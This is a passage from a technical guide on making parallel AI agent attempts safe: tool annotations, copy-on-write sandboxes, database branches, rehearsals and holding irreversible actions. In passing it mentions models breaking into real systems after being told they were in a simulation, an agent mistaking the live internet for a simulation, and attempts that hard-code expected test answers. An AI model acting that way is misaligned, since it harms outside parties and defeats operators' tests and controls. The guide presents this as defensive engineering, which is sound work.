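None of the four annotations is enough to answer either sorting question. A developer can truthfully mark an email tool as non-destructive, because sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing. The same is true of a tool that places a hotel hold or uploads a package. A program that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would run all three without asking. A tool that moves files to the trash may count as destructive even though the user can easily restore them. A blog post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests a separate annotation for reversibility, but the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 did not add one.

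The idempotent annotation is also of limited use because it covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, and eight agents working on the same trip will rarely write the same email.

Operators can use two of the annotations together for a first sort. If a tool is not read-only and is open-world, the operator should assume that its effects reach beyond the state that can be restored. If it is not read-only but is closed-world, the attempt may be able to run it in a private copy. The protocol's maintainers point out in a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog that what counts as outside varies. It may mean anything beyond the machine or anything beyond the company's network.

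All of this assumes that the annotations are true, which the protocol does not guarantee. It defines them as hints and requires clients, the programs that call the tools, to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers warn that a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, and they advise using network controls or sandboxing wherever somebody needs a guarantee. They also report that many servers provide no annotations and that most clients trust any server the user has installed.

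Even an honest author cannot know how an operator will use a tool. A database tool's author, for example, does not know whether it will connect to a test copy or to the live customer records. The maintainers similarly point out that a tool that searches a user's email is neither safe nor dangerous alone, because the risk depends on what else the agent can do with the results. The operator has this information and should therefore decide the final label, using the author's annotations as evidence.

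The model is the least suitable of the three to label actions because it also chooses them, so a mistake about the situation affects both the action and the label. Mythos 5 made such a mistake in the package incident described earlier, when it took the live internet for a simulation. In Metere's design, the operator sets a trust level for each skill (a package of instructions and scripts for an agent) before the run starts, and the agent cannot raise it. He prefers a few fixed levels to a continuous score because an agent could raise a score by arguing for it. He provides a working implementation but no measurements of how well it prevents harm. A model can still be useful for reviewing labels if it is only allowed to make them stricter.

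### The default for an unknown tool

Some tools will have no label because they are new or nobody has examined them. The Model Context Protocol lets a server change its list of tools, so an unfamiliar tool can appear while attempts are running. The protocol's defaults, listed above, treat a tool without annotations as the worst case, but the maintainers note that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

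Metere requires a person to approve every irreversible call from an unverified skill, and denies the call if the operator hasn't designated anyone to ask. He also warns that people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. Parallel attempts make this worse. If each of eight attempts at a trip wants to place a hold, lock a fare and send an email, a person gets 24 requests, 21 of them for plans the company will discard.

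Best-of-n is safer if the system treats an unknown tool as irreversible by default and holds its calls until an attempt has won. A person then sees three requests, all for the plan the company intends to use. If the agent cannot continue without the tool's real result, the system should refuse the call.

This default will sometimes spoil a good attempt, but the operator can see that in the logs, examine the tool and relax its label. A label that is too lenient causes no such visible failure, so the operator may first learn of the mistake from someone who received an email sent by a discarded attempt.

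## Giving each attempt its own copy of files, machines and databases

If an attempt edits a file in its own copy of a project, the operator can discard the edit by deleting the copy. The more of the attempt's environment the copy includes, the more of the attempt's actions the operator can undo this way. But larger copies take longer to make, and copying a running machine creates problems that copying files does not.

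Most of the methods below save time and space through copy-on-write. All the copies share one original, and the system duplicates a part only when an attempt changes it. If eight attempts each change ten files in a 10,000-file project, the system stores 80 new files instead of 80,000.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares common methods by how long they take to save a state and return to it. Docker, in the third row, is a widely used program for running containers. Firecracker, developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs small virtual machines. Dong and colleagues measured the E2B figures on coding tasks, while the other rows give only order-of-magnitude ranges.

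| Copy | Saves files | Saves running programs | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Yes, those in the repository | No | 0.1 to 1 second | 0.1 to 1 second |
| Disk snapshot (Btrfs or LVM on Linux) | Yes | No | 0.01 to 0.1 seconds | 0.01 to 1 second |
| Docker container, saved and restarted | Yes | No | 0.05 to 10 seconds | 1 to 10 seconds |
| Firecracker snapshot | No; the operator saves the disk separately | Yes | 0.2 to 2 seconds | 0.1 to 0.7 seconds |
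| E2B sandbox | Yes | Yes | 1.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

Best-of-n needs only one copy per attempt, so even a ten-second copy adds little time if each attempt runs for several minutes. Tree search saves and restores state far more often. In Dong and colleagues' tests, saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total running time with existing methods.

### Git worktrees

A worktree separates only the files that git tracks. Wang and Zheng point out that agents also install packages, produce build files and change hidden settings files, and git often tracks none of these. Two attempts that each start a test server on the same port will also collide, even if their code is in separate worktrees.

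Worktrees also share one repository, including its branches and its stash, where git keeps changes set aside for later. If one attempt stashes its unfinished work and another then restores the latest stash, the second attempt gets the first one's changes. An operator can avoid this by giving each attempt a full clone of the repository, which takes more disk space.

*Run Parallel Attempts*, from the git hosting company code.storage, describes a stricter procedure. The operator records the exact commit where all attempts will start and creates a temporary branch for each one. This takes little space because a new branch is only a name that points to existing data. Each sandbox gets one branch and one credential, and each write specifies which commit should be the latest on its branch. After comparing every result with the common starting point, the operator turns the winning branch into a normal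 one and deletes the others.

The separate credentials are the most useful part of this procedure. If an attempt's credential works only for its own temporary branch, the attempt cannot push to the shared branch before someone has chosen a winner.

### BranchFS, a copy-on-write filesystem

Wang and Zheng's BranchFS works at a lower level than git. It is a filesystem, so it records a change to the project directory whichever program makes it and whether or not git tracks the file. They contrast this with the coding agent Claude Code, whose snapshots of individual files miss changes made by shell commands such as a package installation. BranchFS runs on Linux without administrator rights, in five steps:

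1. **Frozen origin.** The project directory becomes read-only once attempts exist. Nobody can change it while they run, so the winner's changes will still fit the files they started from.
2. **Change layer.** Each attempt gets an empty layer of its own. When the attempt first modifies a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into this layer and uses that copy from then on. It reads unmodified files from the original, or from a parent attempt's layer if one attempt has started others.
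3. **Deletion markers.** A file that an attempt deletes still exists in the original. BranchFS therefore puts a marker in the attempt's layer, and any search for the file stops at the marker and reports that the file does not exist.
4. **Atomic commit.** BranchFS collects the winner's changed files and markers, applies the deletions, and then copies the changed files to the parent. The commit is atomic, meaning that it takes effect as a whole or not at all.
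5. **Invalidated siblings.** BranchFS raises a counter on the parent. The other attempts started from the old count, so they can no longer commit.

An attempt can also abort. BranchFS then deletes its layer, and the siblings carry on.

BranchFS created an attempt's copy in about 0.3 milliseconds whether the project had 100, 1,000 or 10,000 files, because it only has to make an empty layer. Committing 1 KB of changes took 0.3 milliseconds, and discarding them took the same time. For 1 MB of changes, committing took 2.1 milliseconds and discarding took 0.9. These figures are medians of ten trials on one modest computer, and Wang and Zheng measured only the filesystem, without agents working in it.

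Reading a large file through BranchFS, however, ran at 19% of normal speed, or 82% in a faster mode for unmodified files. Copying whole files is also wasteful for large files, since changing one line of a 2 GB data file means copying all 2 GB. Neither problem is likely to matter for ordinary source code, because an agent spends far longer waiting for the model.

An attempt with its own copy of a project can still change shared files through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). If the link contains an absolute path to a file outside the copy, writing through it changes that file for everyone. Operators can search for such links before starting any attempts and either remove them or make their targets read-only.

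BranchFS also does not control running programs. Wang and Zheng propose, but have not built, a Linux system call, branch(), that would set up each attempt's files and start its programs together, prevent siblings from interfering with each other and reliably stop the losers. Their Python library runs attempts as ordinary processes with optional time limits, but they note that a process can escape an ordinary process group. A program that a losing attempt started in the background might therefore keep sending requests after BranchFS has deleted the attempt's files.

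BranchFS also does not roll back network effects such as a sent email. Wang and Zheng say that a complete solution would have to delay external actions until the commit, and they leave this to future work.

### First to finish or highest score

In BranchFS, the first attempt to commit wins. Wang and Zheng chose this rule because it avoids merging and a program that starts several attempts cannot predict which will succeed. Their library offers both this pattern and best-of-n.

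Taking the first attempt to finish works when a test gives a clear pass or fail. The operator can stop the other attempts at once, which saves computing time and prevents them from taking further actions. If the tests are weak, however, the rule favours shortcuts, because an attempt that writes the expected answers directly into the code will probably finish before one that repairs the fault.

Best-of-n can compare the quality of several working results, but it lets every losing attempt run to the end. In the travel example, stopping seven attempts early might prevent some of the surplus holds, fees and emails. It might also interrupt an attempt after it has paid for a fare lock but before it has recorded the reference, so the operator needs a log of requests stored outside the attempt's own copy.

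The choice also determines who may commit. If the operator wants the highest-scoring attempt but lets attempts commit their own work, the fastest one will invalidate its siblings before the selector has scored them, so only the selector should be able to commit. BranchFS also accepts only one attempt and can't combine results. An operator who wants parts of two attempts has to assemble them in a further attempt and commit that one.

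### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives an attempt its own filesystem and usually its own set of processes, but shares the host's kernel. It therefore isolates installed packages and background programs, which a worktree does not. Saving a container in Docker records its files but not its running programs. This doesn't matter if every attempt starts from a fresh container.

Dong and colleagues tested a method for returning an agent to the middle of its work. The method copies the files back, restarts the agent and repeats its earlier actions. Each return took 14.2 seconds, of which copying the files took only 4% and repeating the actions took about half. Repeating the actions is also unsafe if any of them reached an outside service, a problem that a later section covers.

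Some coding agents restore files with git but leave programs running. The programs' memory may then refer to files that no longer exist. Restoring only the memory causes the opposite problem, since the programs resume with files that have changed since the snapshot. The system has to save and restore files and memory together.

A virtual-machine snapshot can give each attempt its own copy of a machine. According to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, a Firecracker snapshot includes the memory of running processes, so each copy can continue from the same point without restarting anything. The table above shows the overhead. E2B also pauses the machine while saving the snapshot, so the agent can't continue until the machine resumes.

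DeltaBox, Dong and colleagues' own system, is faster because it saves only what has changed. In their coding tests, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the memory. To save a state, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and starts a new one, much as BranchFS does for a new attempt. It also keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process, from which it can start others. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the model anyway, and returning to a saved state takes about 2 milliseconds. DeltaBox can also start up to 64 attempts from one saved state, and each takes 0.6 to 5.1 milliseconds to start.

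This speed comes with weaker separation. DeltaBox runs many attempts inside one virtual machine, where they share the operating system's core, a network proxy and all files outside the task's repository. It neither separates nor restores these. If one attempt changes a settings file elsewhere on the machine, the other attempts see the change, and it remains after that attempt is discarded. For a best-of-n run with eight attempts, a separate virtual machine for each is the better choice, because it gives more complete isolation for about one extra second per copy. DeltaBox is better suited to tree search and training, which need far more copies.

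The selector can also leave files behind, because the tests it runs write caches and temporary files that can affect whatever runs next in the same copy. DeltaBox saves the state before a test and restores it once it has the result. An operator can do the same with any snapshot that is fast enough.

Dong and colleagues note that for remote operations such as database writes, DeltaBox needs either help from the service or a second action that offsets the first.

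### Database branches

A copy of a virtual machine includes a database only if the database runs inside that machine. If it runs elsewhere, the attempt needs a database branch, a separate, writable version of the data. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* expects most branches to be nearly identical, so copy-on-write suits them well because branches share data until one of them changes it.

Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, compare several products that work in different ways:

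- Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, marks a point in the database's log of changes. The new branch shares everything before that point and gets its own computing instance.
- Dolt stores data in a tree, much as git does, and a new branch is only a pointer to the tree's current root.
- Xata and Tiger Data copy blocks of storage underneath the database.

Many of the systems tested in *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang et al., 2026) needed seconds or minutes to provide a branch. Xata and Tiger Data took so long to create branches that the paper leaves them out of its detailed comparison. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one, but Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

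No system completed all five of Ang and colleagues' workloads within the limit of two hours per workload. In the tree-search workload, Dolt finished 170 of the 1,000 steps, and Neon's hosted service, which allowed only 20 live branches at once, finished 33. These failures matter more for tree search and large simulations, which may need hundreds of branches, than for best-of-n. Eight attempts with one branch each are well within Neon's limit, and Dolt completed the software-development workload, in which five workers ran in parallel.

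When attempts run one after another, an ordinary transaction uses fewer resources. The operator opens a transaction, lets the attempt work, records its score and rolls the changes back. Rolling back discards the attempt's data, so the operator can't keep several results side by side and would have to run the winning attempt's changes again. PostgreSQL also has a fast cloning function, but the operator must close every connection to the source database during the copy, which rules it out for most databases in live use.

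Committing the winning attempt can be harder than creating its branch. Dolt can merge a branch into the main database, but Ang and colleagues list no merge function for Neon, so the operator has to repeat the winner's changes on the main database or switch the application to the winner's branch. Switching would lose any orders customers have placed in the main database since the attempts began.

Deleting a branch does not always delete its data. Dolt keeps the full history of discarded branches, and it still held about 64 MB after a workload deleted every branch it had created. If the database contains personal information, the operator needs to know how long the discarded copies remain in storage.

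A branch also copies any work waiting in the database. Many applications store unsent emails in a table, and a separate program sends them. Suppose 200 customer emails are waiting when the operator creates eight branches, and each attempt starts the whole application to test it. The eight copies could send 1,600 emails to real customers, even if no agent calls an email tool. The operator should empty such tables in each branch, or block the connection to the mail server, before any attempt starts.

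### When copies of a running machine share an identity

Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, explains on his blog that clones of a virtual machine have the same memory and even the same processor register contents, so data that should be unique to each machine is duplicated. A new worktree or a fresh container mostly avoids this problem because it does not copy running programs.

#### Random numbers and secrets

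A program produces random numbers from an internal state, so two copies that start with the same state can produce the same numbers. Many programs use random numbers to create identifiers called UUIDs, which Brooker says are widely used as database keys and request labels.

Duplicate identifiers can cause an outside system to treat different attempts' requests as the same request. Suppose eight cloned attempts each request a hotel room using the same request identifier. If the hotel's system treats a repeated identifier as a retry, it may place one hold and return the same booking reference to all eight. When the company then picks a winner and cancels the losers' holds, it unknowingly cancels the winner's too.

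Clones also need to replace secrets and nonces, as *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains. A nonce is a number that an encryption method must use only once with a given key. If two clones encrypt different messages with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper may be able to work out part of the messages.

Virtual-machine software can signal that a machine has been copied. The UAPI Group's technical specification *UAPI.14 VMGenID* describes a random 128-bit identifier that changes whenever somebody clones a machine or restores it to an earlier state. Programs can check this identifier and then replace their random state and identifiers. The Linux kernel does this for its own random number generator. However, Chalios (2022), in *#snapsafe*, notes that other generators and existing UUIDs stayed the same after cloning. A later FOSDEM talk, *#snapsafety*, describes the same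 gap.

Developers therefore still have to do part of the work. AWS warns that all machines started from one image share any identifiers, secrets or random state created while the image was being built. It advises developers to create these after each machine starts, and provides a hook (a piece of code that runs at that point) for resetting them. AWS also recommends taking random numbers from the operating system's secure source. Developers can test for duplicates by starting two machines from the same image, having each create an identifier, and checking that the identifiers differ.

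#### Connections and accounts

Open connections don't survive copying well, because the service at the other end isn't copied. Dong and colleagues found that common software for calling language models keeps connections and background threads open. Copying such a process leaves half-open connections and locks held by threads that don't exist in the copy, which can make the program fail. DeltaBox avoids this by keeping the connections in a separate program. Cloned machines may also have the same network address, so two on the same network can conflict.

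Logins cause a less visible problem. If an agent signs in to a service before the snapshot, every copy starts with the same session, so the service treats all eight attempts as one customer. The attempts may share a shopping basket, and if one signs out, the service may sign out all of them. The service's records also won't show which attempt placed which order, so the operator can't easily tell what to cancel.

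It is safest to take the snapshot before the agent signs in, then give each copy its own credential and new connections. If all eight credentials belong to one company account, though, the attempts still share its basket, balance and call limits, and the operator should treat these as shared state.

### Live websites

An operator cannot take a snapshot of a website that belongs to someone else. An attempt changes the browser's state, such as open pages, scroll position and text typed into a form, but it can also change orders, messages and account settings, which are stored on the site's own servers.

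Early research avoided this problem by using copies of websites. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested agents on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted sites that researchers can reset. To return to an earlier page, their system reset the environment and repeated the actions that had led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text already entered. Search raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o from 15.0% to 19.2%. That score is far out of date, and the method does not work on a live shop, where nobody can reset the server and repeating a purchase buys the item again.

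Koh and colleagues also compared tree search with what is effectively best-of-n, where a model selects from several complete runs. On 200 tasks from a related benchmark, the success rate of best-of-n levelled off at about 30% after seven runs, while tree search reached 37%. They considered complete runs less practical because each must finish before it can be scored, which makes it harder to prevent destructive actions (those that irreversibly change the site, such as placing an order). They suggested a classifier to block these actions but did not build one.

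*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make returning to an earlier page safer. It looks for the nearest page that it can reach directly by its address and that stays the same when reloaded, then opens that page in a second browser tab and repeats only the remaining steps, such as scrolling or filling in a field. Along the way, it compares the part of the page around the next button or field with the same part from the first visit. If everything matches, it continues in the second tab; otherwise, it closes that tab and leaves the original page as it was.

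The second tab keeps the agent's place on the site, but it doesn't protect the site from changes. Both tabs use the same signed-in session, so any change a repeated step makes on the server affects both. The method's safety therefore depends on how well the system recognises destructive actions and avoids repeating them.

WebOperator checks for destructive actions twice. Before an action, it flags most button clicks and any use of the Enter key to submit text, but treats links as safe. Afterwards, it looks at the requests the browser sent. It counts requests of the type normally used to fetch a page as harmless, and those normally used to submit or delete data as destructive. The second check classed only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance as destructive.

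False alarms like these do little harm, since the system only postpones the action. Missed actions are more serious. The first check treats every action as safe if the user is not signed in, so it would not flag a guest booking or a message sent through a public contact form. A form like the one used for the false police tip described earlier would also pass if it needed no login. Treating links as safe misses links that perform an action when opened. The second check can catch some of these cases, but only after the action has happened.

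WebOperator also does not undo destructive actions. It tries safe actions first and generally leaves destructive ones until later. After carrying one out, it marks all earlier pages as unreachable and continues from the new state. This is sensible for a single agent finishing a task, but in best-of-n with eight attempts, the seven losing ones could each carry out a destructive action and leave behind a changed account or an order.

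With GPT-4o and a limit of 20 steps, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks. On 129 tasks on real websites, it completed 63.6%, against 48.8% for an earlier agent. Tests on a smaller set of 155 tasks show how much each part contributed:

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Several candidate actions per step, no tree search | 54.8% |
| With simple tree search | 51.6% |
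| With destructive-action handling and direct return to saved addresses | 51.6% |
| With a better rule for choosing the next action | 58.7% |
| With the second tab | 60.0% |

Simple tree search made the agent worse, and most of the later gain came from choosing actions better. The second tab added 1.3 percentage points, or two tasks out of 155, which could easily be chance. None of these figures measures the side effects that discarded attempts leave behind, because the benchmarks score only whether the agent completed its task. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that on sites that change constantly, the comparison may always fail, leaving the agent unable to go back.

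When parallel attempts use a live site, separate browser profiles keep their cookies and sessions apart, and separate accounts also keep their baskets and settings apart. The attempts still share any limited stock, such as hotel rooms, and neither measure can undo a submitted form. If the site's owner offers a test version, the attempts can use that. Otherwise they should only read pages and prepare entries, without submitting anything. Some systems have a model predict the next page instead of opening it, a form of rehearsal covered in the next section.

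## Rehearsing actions without performing them

A copy of a machine or database lets an attempt try things out on systems that the operator controls. For a payment service or a booking site, the closest substitute is a rehearsal, which gives the attempt an idea of what an action would do without performing it. Rehearsals differ mainly in where the answer comes from:

| Rehearsal | Source of the answer | What it can reveal | What it misses |
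|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The real service, which processes the request but doesn't carry it out | Whether the service would accept the request now, and what would change | Anything that happens after the service accepts the request |
| Test mode | A separate version of the service, run by the same provider | Whether a series of calls works together | How real customers, cards and stock would respond |
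| Mock or recorded service | A program that the operator runs, or saved answers | Whether the attempt handles known answers correctly | Whatever the mock's author or the recording left out |
| Predicted outcome | A model | What would probably happen, for almost any tool or site | Facts that the model doesn't have, such as today's price |

The kinds lower in the table cover more actions, but their answers are generally less reliable.

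### Dry runs by the real service

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, sets up servers and other infrastructure from a written configuration. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan command reads the current state of the remote objects, compares it with the configuration and lists the changes that would make the two match. Nothing changes until someone applies the plan. The command can return a code showing whether the plan failed, contains changes or contains none, so a selector can reject failed attempts without reading the plan's text.

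If each attempt saves its plan to a file, the operator can compare the plans and apply the chosen one. The files hold passwords and other sensitive values in readable form, so the discarded plans need the same protection as the chosen one.

Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, originally offered only a dry run on the user's computer, which missed every check that the server makes. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes a version that runs on the server. The server fills in default values, validates the request and passes it through the admission controllers, programs that can refuse or alter a request. It then returns the resulting object without storing it. The `kubectl diff` command shows how that object differs from the live one, including any changes that weren't in the request.

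The server does no further checks. According to the documentation for Knative, software for running applications on Kubernetes, a dry run starts no containers and contacts no external systems, so a request that names a nonexistent container image might pass.

Dry runs can also reject plans that would work. The server stores nothing during a dry run, so an agent can't rehearse an action that depends on an earlier one. For example, if it rehearses creating a project area and then placing a program inside it, the second request fails because the area doesn't exist. Terraform largely avoids this problem by planning a whole configuration at once.

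### Test modes

A test mode is a separate version of a service in which requests have no real consequences. The payment company Stripe calls its test environments sandboxes. According to its *Testing use cases*, developers can create customers, charge cards and issue refunds there without involving any bank or card network. The sandbox stores what an agent creates during an attempt, so the agent can rehearse a charge and then refund it.

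Stripe's *Test your integration* describes test card numbers that produce successful payments, declines and disputes. Testing with these numbers can show whether an agent copes with a declined card, but not whether the traveller's own card would work, because a sandbox doesn't accept real cards. A selector should give an attempt no credit for a successful test payment, since the payment may have gone through only because the agent used a number that always succeeds.

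Stripe keeps test objects out of live mode, so the system has to repeat the winning attempt's calls there. The new calls return new identifiers, so if the attempt put a test payment reference in a draft email, the system must replace that reference before sending the email.

A call to Stripe is real if the program sends a live key with it, even if the operator has switched to a sandbox on Stripe's website. The operator should give attempts only a test key and keep the live key where the attempts can't read it.

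Test modes can also let parallel attempts interfere with each other. Stripe allows up to five sandboxes, so if eight attempts ran at once, some would have to share a sandbox. Stripe also warns that one test can leave a card in a state that affects later tests, and advises using a different test card for each independent scenario.

Besides sandboxes, some Stripe accounts have an older test mode that shares settings with the live account, so changing a setting there can affect real customers. Stripe doesn't email customers from a sandbox by default, but a user can manually send an invoice or receipt from the website. A computer-use agent with access to the website could do the same.

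### Mock and recorded services

A mock service is a program that imitates a real service. The operator either writes its responses or records the real service's responses and replays them. Each attempt can have its own mock, so no request reaches the provider and the attempts share no state through the provider.

A recording covers only requests that somebody has already made. If an agent asks about different dates, the mock has to return an error or invent an answer. An error may lower an attempt's score even though the request was sensible, and an invented answer may raise the score of an attempt that depends on a room that doesn't exist. Hand-written mocks contain their authors' assumptions. If the author assumed that every hotel hold was free to cancel, the mock won't show the fee that a real hotel would charge.

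*WebAnything* (2026) builds copies of real websites as environments for agents and measures how closely they match the originals. On 14 page states from five sites, its copies scored 0.92 out of 1 for pixels and 0.85 for text. Copies from another system, WebHarbor, scored 0.81 for pixels but 0.26 for text. A copy can therefore look much like the original while most of its text is wrong, which is a serious fault if the agent has to read prices and cancellation terms. Neither score measures whether the buttons work as they do on the real site.

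### Predicted outcomes

A language model can also predict what an action would do. In 2024 Gu and colleagues introduced WebDreamer, in which a model describes the likely result of each candidate action and a judge model chooses among the actions. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published the same year, replaced the tools with a language model to look for risky behaviour in agents.

Researchers have since trained models specifically as simulators. *WebWorld* (2026) does this for web pages and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) for agents more generally. When an agent rehearses sending an email this way, the model only predicts the result, and no email is sent. This works even for services that offer no dry run or test mode.

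#### How often a simulated success is real

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent inside the WebWorld simulator, mainly to make it resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages. They also ran the agent in a real browser, so the simulated and real results can be compared. The agent had 150 form-filling tasks. A judge model decided whether it had completed each task in the simulator, while a fixed check examined the submitted form in the browser.

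| Result | Before training | After training in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in both | 23.1% | 42.9% |
| Succeeded only in the simulator | 51.8% | 36.4% |
| Succeeded only in the browser | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Failed in both | 22.7% | 19.1% |

These figures imply that 31% of the runs that passed in the simulator also worked in the browser before training, and 54% did afterwards. A pass was weak evidence of success, because 26% of all browser runs worked before training and 44% afterwards. A failure was more informative, since fewer than one in ten of the runs that failed in the simulator worked in the browser. This suggests using a simulator to drop weak attempts and a more reliable check to approve the chosen one.

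The comparison matches separate runs of the same task, so ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of the disagreement. The simulator also made mistakes. It could display a value that the agent had never entered, and it accepted badly formed actions that the browser rejected. The judge sometimes accepted wrong arithmetic.

The judge alone probably doesn't explain most of the gap. It accepted only 7.5% to 10.4% of the failed runs when it assessed recordings from the real browser, but roughly two thirds of the runs that failed in the browser had passed in the simulator. The simulated pages are a likely cause, although Hashmi and colleagues say their tests don't separate the possible causes.

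Some of the worst results came from tasks that asked for the cheapest option meeting several conditions, much like choosing a hotel. No run of these tasks passed in the browser at any stage tested, but the judge accepted 40% to 58% of runs in the simulator.

Repeating a rehearsal doesn't reliably expose such errors. Of the 67 tasks the trained agent never completed in the browser, 29 had passed in the simulator on all three tries.

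The simulator also ranked two intermediate versions of the agent in the wrong order. The earlier one scored 78.0% in the simulator and the later one 77.1%, but in the browser they scored 31.8% and 43.6%. Browser scores varied considerably between runs, so the size of the difference in the browser is uncertain. Even so, a selector shouldn't rely on a one-point lead in a simulator.

#### Whether better predictions would help

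A selector also has to interpret a prediction correctly. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* tested WebDreamer on 360 desktop tasks. With a 15-step limit, looking one step ahead lowered the success rate from 43.8% to 41.4%. With a 50-step limit, it made almost no difference.

The same researchers then replaced the predictions with real screenshots from the trial machines described earlier. Seeing two steps ahead raised the 15-step success rate to 48.0%. But when the agent also had a tutorial for the task, even the real screenshots brought no significant improvement.

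In the runs that failed despite these screenshots, the most common problem was misjudging whether the task was complete. The judge might see an accurate screenshot of an unfinished task and still choose to stop. The experiments used one family of fairly small models, which chose single steps, so larger models choosing among whole attempts might benefit more.

Simulators may be more useful for training agents than for helping them look ahead during a task. *DynaWeb* (2026) trained a web agent on simulated pages and tested it on 15 live websites. On most of them, it did better than an agent that used a simulator to look ahead. Training on simulated pages also leaves real sites unchanged.

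Predictions are safer when the real answer soon replaces them. The system in *Speculative Actions* guesses a tool's answer and starts the next step early, as Fareed's does, then keeps that step only if the real answer leads to the same call. The guesses predicted the next call correctly up to 55% of the time, which saved up to 20% of the running time. This works well for searches, but checking a guess about an email or a purchase requires performing the action.

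### Example – twenty attempts and an imperfect rehearsal

When few attempts are good, even a fairly accurate rehearsal can lead the selector to choose a bad one. The following calculation illustrates this with assumed rates and is not a published result.

Suppose 2% of attempts would succeed on the real system. All of these pass the rehearsal, but so do 5% of the attempts that would fail. Of 1,000 attempts, the 20 that would succeed pass, along with 49 of the 980 that would fail. Only 20 of the 69 attempts that pass, or about 29%, would succeed on the real system.

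An operator now makes 20 attempts, and the selector picks at random among those that pass. Each attempt has a 6.9% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.069)^20, or about 76%. Only 29% of passing attempts work when the system performs their actions for real, so the selector picks a working attempt in 0.76 × 0.29, or about 22%, of cases and one that will fail in 54%.

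| Attempts | No attempt passes | Winner works | Winner fails | Winner works, with a perfect rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56% | 13% | 31% | 15% |
| 20 | 24% | 22% | 54% | 33% |
| 100 | Under 1% | 29% | 71% | 87% |

The rehearsal is still useful, because an attempt that passes it is over 14 times as likely to work as one chosen blindly. But the winner has at most a 29% chance of working, however many attempts are made. Beyond a certain point, the operator gains more from a stricter rehearsal than from more attempts.

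A selector that scores the passing attempts may do even worse than one that picks at random. Suppose a mock airline still offers a cheap fare that the real airline has withdrawn. An attempt that relies on this fare will have the cheapest plan, so a selector that scores plans by price will tend to choose it, even though it can't be booked.

A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If it also passes all the good attempts and 5% of the bad ones, only two or three of the 980 failures get through both checks, and 89% of the remaining attempts work. If both checks make the same mistakes, only 29% of the remaining attempts work, the same as with one check. Running a simulator twice may therefore add little, while following it with a dry run by the real service is likely to catch different errors.

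The assumed 5% is also optimistic for a learned simulator, given that about two thirds of the failures in Hashmi and colleagues' tests passed.

### Changes after the rehearsal

Even a perfect rehearsal shows only what an action would do under the conditions at the time. HashiCorp warns that other changes to a system can make the final effect differ from the one shown in an earlier plan, and advises checking the final plan before applying it.

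Best-of-n lengthens the delay between a dry run and the real action because the selector usually waits for the slowest attempt. If one attempt rehearses a booking after two minutes and another takes forty, the first result is 38 minutes old when the selector compares them. The operator can reduce this delay by doing all the dry runs together after the last attempt finishes. The attempts then face nearly the same prices and stock, though the system still has to check whether conditions have changed before it releases the winner's actions.

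Terraform has an option that speeds up planning by not reading the current state of remote objects. A plan made this way can miss changes that someone else has made, so the option is a poor choice when agents act in parallel.

### Dry runs with effects of their own

The real service has to do some work to answer a dry run, and that work can have side effects. In Kubernetes, a company can add its own admission controllers, which might record usage or notify another system whenever they check a request. *KEP-576*, a Kubernetes design document for dry runs, also lists built-in controllers that could have side effects, including one that enforces quotas.

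Kubernetes rejects a dry run unless every admission controller involved declares that it has no side effects in this mode. Like the tool annotations discussed earlier, this safeguard depends on the declarations being true.

While planning, Terraform can run an outside program to look up a value. Old Terraform documentation states that such a program should have no observable side effects, because Terraform runs it again each time it refreshes its view of the remote objects. Some programs don't meet this condition. In *Conditional run for data.external resource*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user describes a service that fails if it receives the same input twice. If eight attempts planned with that input, the first could succeed and the others could fail for reasons unrelated to their quality. A reply in another thread, *Only apply data resource for initial create*, warns that lookups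 with side effects can also make a later apply fail.

Terraform normally locks its record of the infrastructure while it plans, so attempts that plan against the same workspace can block each other, and some may get an error. HashiCorp calls it dangerous to turn off the lock when others might be running commands. The operator can instead set how long each plan waits for the lock, or run the plans one after another.

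### What to tell the agent

Models wrongly told they were in a simulation have broken into real systems, so an operator shouldn't rely on the prompt to keep a rehearsal harmless. Test keys and a network that reaches only the mock services are better protection, because they work whether or not the agent treats the rehearsal as real.

It is also safer to tell the agent to treat every action as real. An agent that thinks its actions have no real effects may take risks it would avoid on a live system, so its rehearsal would poorly predict its behaviour there. Agents may recognise a mock anyway, as some did with the copy of Epoch AI's website.

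### Actions that nobody can rehearse

Many services have no dry run or test mode, and rehearsing some actions reveals little. A mock mailbox can show that an email has a valid address and the right attachment, but not how the recipient will respond. A hotel's availability page may show a free room, but someone else can book it unless the agent places an actual hold.

In such cases the agent can record the exact request and continue on a stated assumption, for example that the hotel will accept the hold. The selector can then prefer plans that depend on fewer untested assumptions. The request can be sent only after the selector has chosen a winner.

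## Holding irreversible actions until a winner is chosen

In best-of-n, only the winning attempt's emails and payments should go through, but the selector has to compare the attempts before it can pick a winner. Until then, the system can store each email or payment request as a held action. It can then carry out the winner's requests and delete the rest, so nobody has to retract a losing attempt's email.

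### The older rule about output

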